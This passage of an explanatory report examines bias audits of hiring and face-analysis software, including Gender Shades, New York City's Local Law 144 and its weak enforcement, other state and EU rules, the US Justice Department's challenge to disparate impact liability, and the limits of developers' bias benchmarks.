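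Even an audit that does all this cannot certify that a system is fair. The yes-or-no hiring test by Vohra and Ravikiran was unusually precise, but it could not rule out a gap of half a percentage point between Black and white applicants. A gap of that size against Black applicants would mean 5,000 fewer of them shortlisted for every million who applied. The test also covered only names, so the same models could still penalize people for their dialect, a disability or a gap in employment.

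## Who requires bias audits, and do audits change anything?

Few governments require bias audits. New York City was the first to require them for commercial hiring software, but employers there do not have to fix any bias an audit finds. There is good evidence that an audit can improve a product. Three companies made their face analysis software much fairer within months of an audit that named them. Nobody has shown that New York's law has made hiring fairer, and many of the audits employers published under it were too weak to show whether the software was biased.

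### An audit that named companies

Face analysis software guesses facts about people, such as their sex, from photographs. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial products, from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. They first found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 percent of one standard collection of test photographs and 86.2 percent of another. A product could score well on these while often failing on darker skin, so they built a more balanced collection from pictures of members of parliament. On this collection, the products got the sex wrong for at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women.

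The auditors sent the companies their results in December 2017 and named them publicly two months later. IBM released a new version 66 days after the warning, and Microsoft and Megvii did so after about six months. In August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, tested the three products again on the same photographs. They added products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. For each company, this is the gap in error rates between the group with the most errors and the group with the fewest:

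| Company | In the first audit? | Gap in May 2017 (points) | Gap in August 2018 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |

The three named companies also cut their overall error rates by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so they reduced the gap without losing accuracy.

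The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks, because nobody had tested their products in 2017 and they may have been improving too. But IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their new versions, which suggests that it at least sped up their improvements. The audited companies could also have tuned their products to the test. The auditors had not given them the photographs, but had described the collection well enough for someone to rebuild it.

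Face recognition was still unfair after guesses about sex improved. A later US government study of 189 algorithms found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and Black faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. IBM tried to address bias by making its data more diverse, but it collected photographs from Flickr without the consent of the people in them.

Conditions for this audit were unusually good. Anyone could rent the products, every photograph had a right answer, and each company could see that its competitors had been audited too. The hospital risk score also improved after an audit, but in that case the researchers had rare access to the data and the manufacturer cooperated. Outsiders can rarely test hiring software in either way, which is one argument for requiring employers to commission audits.

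### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. Employers in the city may use certain automated tools to hire or promote people only if an independent auditor has tested the tools for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tools. Employers that break the law face fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

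The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" the employer's own judgement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool meets this test under the city's rules in any of three cases: the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule a different conclusion. Suppose two banks buy the same résumé-scoring software. A bank that gives the score 40 percent of the weight and two interviews 30 percent each needs an audit. The other bank doesn't need one if it gives the score 30 percent and the interviews 35 percent each, although the same bias could keep applicants from getting jobs at both.

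The auditor has to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The audit does not have to cover age or disability. If a tool gives scores instead of accepting or rejecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss bias among the top scorers. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median, but the top 20 are 15 men and five women. The auditor would report an impact ratio of 1.00 for women, but if the employer interviews only the top 20, the impact ratio for getting an interview is 0.33.

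Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose audit finds a ratio of 0.50 can publish the result, notify its applicants and keep using the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but this one does not require the employer to find the cause, change the software or look for an alternative. Applicants may ask to be assessed another way, but the employer has to agree only if some other law requires it, for example because of a disability.

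The city's theory was that publicizing the audits would reduce bias, because applicants would avoid employers with biased tools and employers would demand better software. That depends on applicants finding and understanding the audits.

### Few employers published anything

To find out whether applicants could do this, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices about automated tools. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had published an audit.

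These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer with no published audit might use no such tool, might have decided that its tool had too little influence for the law to cover it, or might have broken the law, and an outsider cannot tell which. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 answered, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses.

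Employers also had a reason not to publish bad results. A published ratio below 0.80 could help a rejected applicant sue under federal law. The fine for a single violation that lasts all year is at most $547,500, and a discrimination case can cost more. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. They also said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, failed the four-fifths rule. Yet only nine of the 386 impact ratios the Cornell study found in published reports were below 0.80. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the study began, though it may have stopped using the tool.

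If employers are more likely to publish favourable results, the published audits make hiring software look fairer than it is. Even an accurate report would be of limited use to applicants. An applicant who saw a ratio of 0.75 might ask for a human reviewer without knowing whether the employer's recruiters were more biased. *Null Compliance* therefore recommends that employers publish the same figures for human reviewers.

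The law may have changed some behaviour. One company told the researchers that it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. That made its hiring fairer only if the people who took over the decisions were less biased than the tools.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2 percent of the 500 largest US companies. Of these audits, 53 percent contained at least one impact ratio below 0.80. This is compatible with the much lower figure from the Cornell study, because a single audit can contain 20 or more ratios and the later sample was larger. The low ratios came from comparisons between racial groups or combinations of race and sex, and none came from comparing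 all men with all women.

The most common weakness was missing data. In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants had not stated their race or sex, and the auditor left them out of the ratios. Several audits left out far more people than they counted.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. Suppose *s* of a group's *n* known applicants were selected, and *x* other applicants did not state their group. If all *x* belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie somewhere between these limits:

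*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*)

When some applicants don't state their race, a published ratio of selection rates can be consistent with anything from severe bias against Black applicants to a preference for them. Suppose a tool selected 100 of the 200 applicants who gave their race as Black, and 55 percent of white applicants. The published ratio is 0.50 ÷ 0.55 = 0.91. Another 100 applicants did not state their race. If all of them were Black and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 100 ÷ 300 and the ratio would be 0.61. If all of them were Black and the tool selected them all, the rate would be 200 ÷ 300 and the ratio would be 1.21.

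By this calculation, 70 percent of the ratios in the real audits could have been below 0.80. That is a worst case, since the people who withhold their race will not all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed these people had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the share fell to 28 percent.

The law allows an auditor to use test data instead when there are too few records of real applicants, and 16 percent of the reports did so. In one, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so the audit could not show whether the tool itself was biased.

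The law also lets an auditor pool records from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit that contains few or none of its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found apparently identical results in reports from different companies, including the airline JetBlue and the drug company Pfizer. If JetBlue sets a much higher pass mark than the other employers in the pool, the combined ratio could hide a gap at JetBlue.

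### How the city enforced the law

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mostly on complaints to enforce Local Law 144. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the first two years of enforcement and called it ineffective. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies, some involving doubts about auditors' independence and their data.

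Few people had complained, but the complaints system may explain why. The Comptroller's staff called the city's information line to report problems with hiring tools, and 75 percent of their calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer. Even with a working phone line, few applicants would know they had something to report.

The department took the names of all 32 companies from researchers' lists of companies that had published audits. The 17 possible violations therefore came from employers that had at least tried to comply. The review could not measure how many others should have published an audit but did not.

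The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that it agreed to carry out ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement. The department's changes include better handling of complaints and more use of the city's technical experts. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up ways to find violations without complaints, or to investigate all the possible violations the Comptroller had identified. An employer that publishes nothing therefore still faces little risk of enforcement unless somebody complains.

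New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated decision tools affect employees, but it does not add a duty to correct bias.

### Other laws in late 2026

Most other governments have chosen not to copy New York's audits, or have postponed similar duties.

In 2024, Colorado passed the most ambitious state law. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, and to assess their systems regularly. The state delayed the law and then replaced it before it took effect.

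In Illinois, employers have been liable since January 2026 if their use of AI has a discriminatory effect, and they may not use postcodes as a proxy for a protected characteristic. They must also tell employees when they use AI in decisions about them. The state drafted detailed rules on how to give notice but had postponed them by June, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The law does not require an audit or define a good one, but it gives careful employers a reason to audit, because they have to test their software to know whether it has a discriminatory effect.

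California employment rules that took effect in October 2025 let a court or agency consider whether an employer tested its software for bias, how good and recent the test was, and what the employer did about the results. A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 will also allow evidence of testing in discrimination cases. An employer gains more from an honest audit under these rules than in New York, where an audit's main legal effect may be to supply evidence to people who sue. But judges would have to recognise a bad audit, and an employer can still decide that it is safer not to test.

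The European Union's AI Act treats software for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits as high-risk, and requires the makers of such software to check their data for possible bias. For most of these uses, the makers assess their own compliance, without an outside auditor. These requirements were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has delayed them until December 2027. The amendments that delayed them also give companies wider permission to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias.

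That permission could make outcome audits much more reliable, since an auditor can't compare groups without knowing who belongs to them. But a company must keep the information it collects for an audit separate from the software and staff that make the decisions, or it may be misused, as the Dutch benefits office misused nationality. In the United States, by contrast, the EEOC has proposed to stop requiring employers to report the race and sex of their workforce.

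### The case against disparate impact

The US government now argues that much of the law behind outcome audits is unconstitutional. In December 2025, CBS News reported, the Justice Department ended disparate impact liability under a separate part of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organisations that receive federal money. According to the lawyers de Kervor and Levine, the department issued an opinion on employment in June 2026, then another concluding that the federal law against lending discrimination does not authorise disparate impact claims either.

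On employment, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) observes that nearly every job requirement affects some groups more than others. It argues that if employers are liable for unequal results, they will watch the racial results of their requirements and adjust them to avoid lawsuits. But an employer that changes a neutral requirement to alter the racial balance is, in the opinion's view, treating people differently because of race. The opinion concludes that because the government may not order employers to do that, it may not pressure them to do it either.

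The main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better than others and the city feared a disparate impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself unlawful discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a lawsuit.

The opinion would keep disparate impact only as a way to uncover practices that are probably intentional discrimination. An employer would only need to show that its practice rationally serves a valid purpose. A plaintiff would have to prove which practice caused the gap and identify an equally effective alternative that causes a smaller gap. An employer might then defend software that marks down applicants who live far away by saying that those applicants are more likely to be late, even if almost everyone who lives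 nearby is white.

A group of former officials, including two former heads of the EEOC, replied on 1 July. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), they argue that the opinion ignores part of the statute, which since 1964 has also banned practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They say the opinion relies heavily on one judge's separate opinion in the New Haven case, although the majority had found a way to apply both rules. They also say it offers no evidence that disparate impact law pushes employers into decisions based on race. In their view, disparate impact law is one of the few legal reasons for employers to check whether their software creates unjustified barriers.

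The New Haven case shows that the pressure can be real, and software makes it easier to give in to, because a vendor could add points to one group's scores until every impact ratio reached 0.80. But an unequal result can also reveal a faulty measure, as with the hospital risk score, which its makers corrected without using anybody's race. The Justice Department's response to a similar correction in hiring software might depend on why the employer made it. An employer would have a good defence if it wanted a better measure of ability, but might not if it wanted a different racial balance.

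The opinion does not bind courts or change the statute. It concerns the law on race, sex, religion and national origin, so it does not decide the age claim against Workday. State and local audit requirements remain in force, according to the National Law Review. The opinion may still affect how much testing employers do. Labour economists interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) said they had seen fewer new clients for broad audits in recent years. Another economist had seen more interest in detailed analyses by race, sex and age, including of practices that might disadvantage white men.

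### Do paired audits escape the objection?

The Office of Legal Counsel says that the law guarantees equal treatment, not equal outcomes, and reads the ban on discrimination "because of" race as covering cases in which race made the difference. A paired audit measures something very close to that. An employer can correct what the audit finds without a racial target, by hiding names from the software or replacing the model and then accepting whatever results follow.

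Paired audits should appeal to people on both sides of this dispute because they detect unequal treatment of any group. Under the opinion, the law protects majority and minority groups equally, so the audits in which recent language models preferred women and Black applicants are evidence of possible discrimination against men and white applicants.

They still face legal difficulties. A claim of disparate treatment usually requires proof of intent, and an employer can say that it neither knew about nor wanted its model's preference. Claiming ignorance would be harder after an audit had revealed the preference, so a cautious employer has a reason not to commission one. The remedy can also raise the objection again, because giving Black applicants a bonus to offset a model's preference for white names would be a decision based on race.

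A more important limit is that a paired audit by race would have passed the hospital score, because the score did not use race. Paired audits can continue despite the Justice Department's objection, but they cannot replace the tests the department objects to.

### What AI developers test

A bank or employer that uses a language model may hope that the developer has already checked it for bias. Developers publish system cards, which describe the tests they ran before releasing a model. In their 2025 system cards for Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, Anthropic and OpenAI reported results on a standard test, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ).

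BBQ consists of multiple-choice questions about short stories. Some stories don't contain the answer, as in the question about two unemployed people that researchers put to GPT-4, and the correct response is that the answer is unknown. Other stories do contain the answer, and these test whether the model uses the facts in the story even when they contradict a stereotype.

The test covers many groups, including disabled people, but none of its questions involve choosing between job applicants or setting an interest rate. GPT-4 did very well on questions of this kind and still recommended that Julia lead the workshop on weddings. The questions are also old, public and easy to recognise. Although a poor score would be a warning, a good score is little evidence of how the model would rank 200 applications for a nursing post.

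OpenAI has also studied whether ChatGPT answers users differently depending on their names. In 2024 it reported that fewer than 1 percent of the differences it found reflected a harmful stereotype. This finding is relevant to someone who asks ChatGPT for career advice, but it doesn't show whether ChatGPT treats job applicants differently by name when an employer uses it to assess them, because the employer is then the user and the applicant's name appears only in a document.

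Developers know how to run the more relevant test. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic published a paired audit of Claude 2 that covered 70 kinds of decision, including loans and job offers, and released the questions for others to use. A developer could repeat such an audit for every new model and publish the result for each group with its margin of error. The employer or lender would still have to audit the finished product.

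### False assurance

The strongest criticism of weak audits is that they can do more harm than no audit, because people trust them. Some news coverage of Local Law 144 described it as making companies prove that their software was free from racial and gender bias, which the law has never required. Gerchick and colleagues found similar claims in the audits and in companies' descriptions of them. One report that relied entirely on test data marked every result green, for "clear". A vendor wrote that its audit ensured that "any biases" did not influence its screening, but the public version omitted the number of people in each group. Another auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked the race or sex of most applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool.

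When a system passes an audit, the employer may stop looking for bias, an applicant who suspects discrimination may give up, and a regulator with few staff may move on to another company. Auditors are also paid by the companies they test, so an auditor that often gives failing results may lose clients to one that doesn't.

The case for weak audits is that they make employers ask questions they would otherwise avoid. *Null Compliance* argues that the law is most likely to change the industry by making employers measure their results and consider whether they need the tools at all. Outsiders could also check the audit reports, and without them nobody would have known about the random scores or the missing applicants.

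That benefit depends on publishing the figures, however poor they are. A report that gives the number of applicants in each group, and the number whose group is unknown, lets a reader see how little it proves, which a green label alone does not. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require employers to send every audit to the regulator, which would publish them in one place and keep the old ones. Employers could then no longer quietly replace a bad result with a better one. But an employer could still publish the same low ratio every year unless the law also required it to act on the findings.
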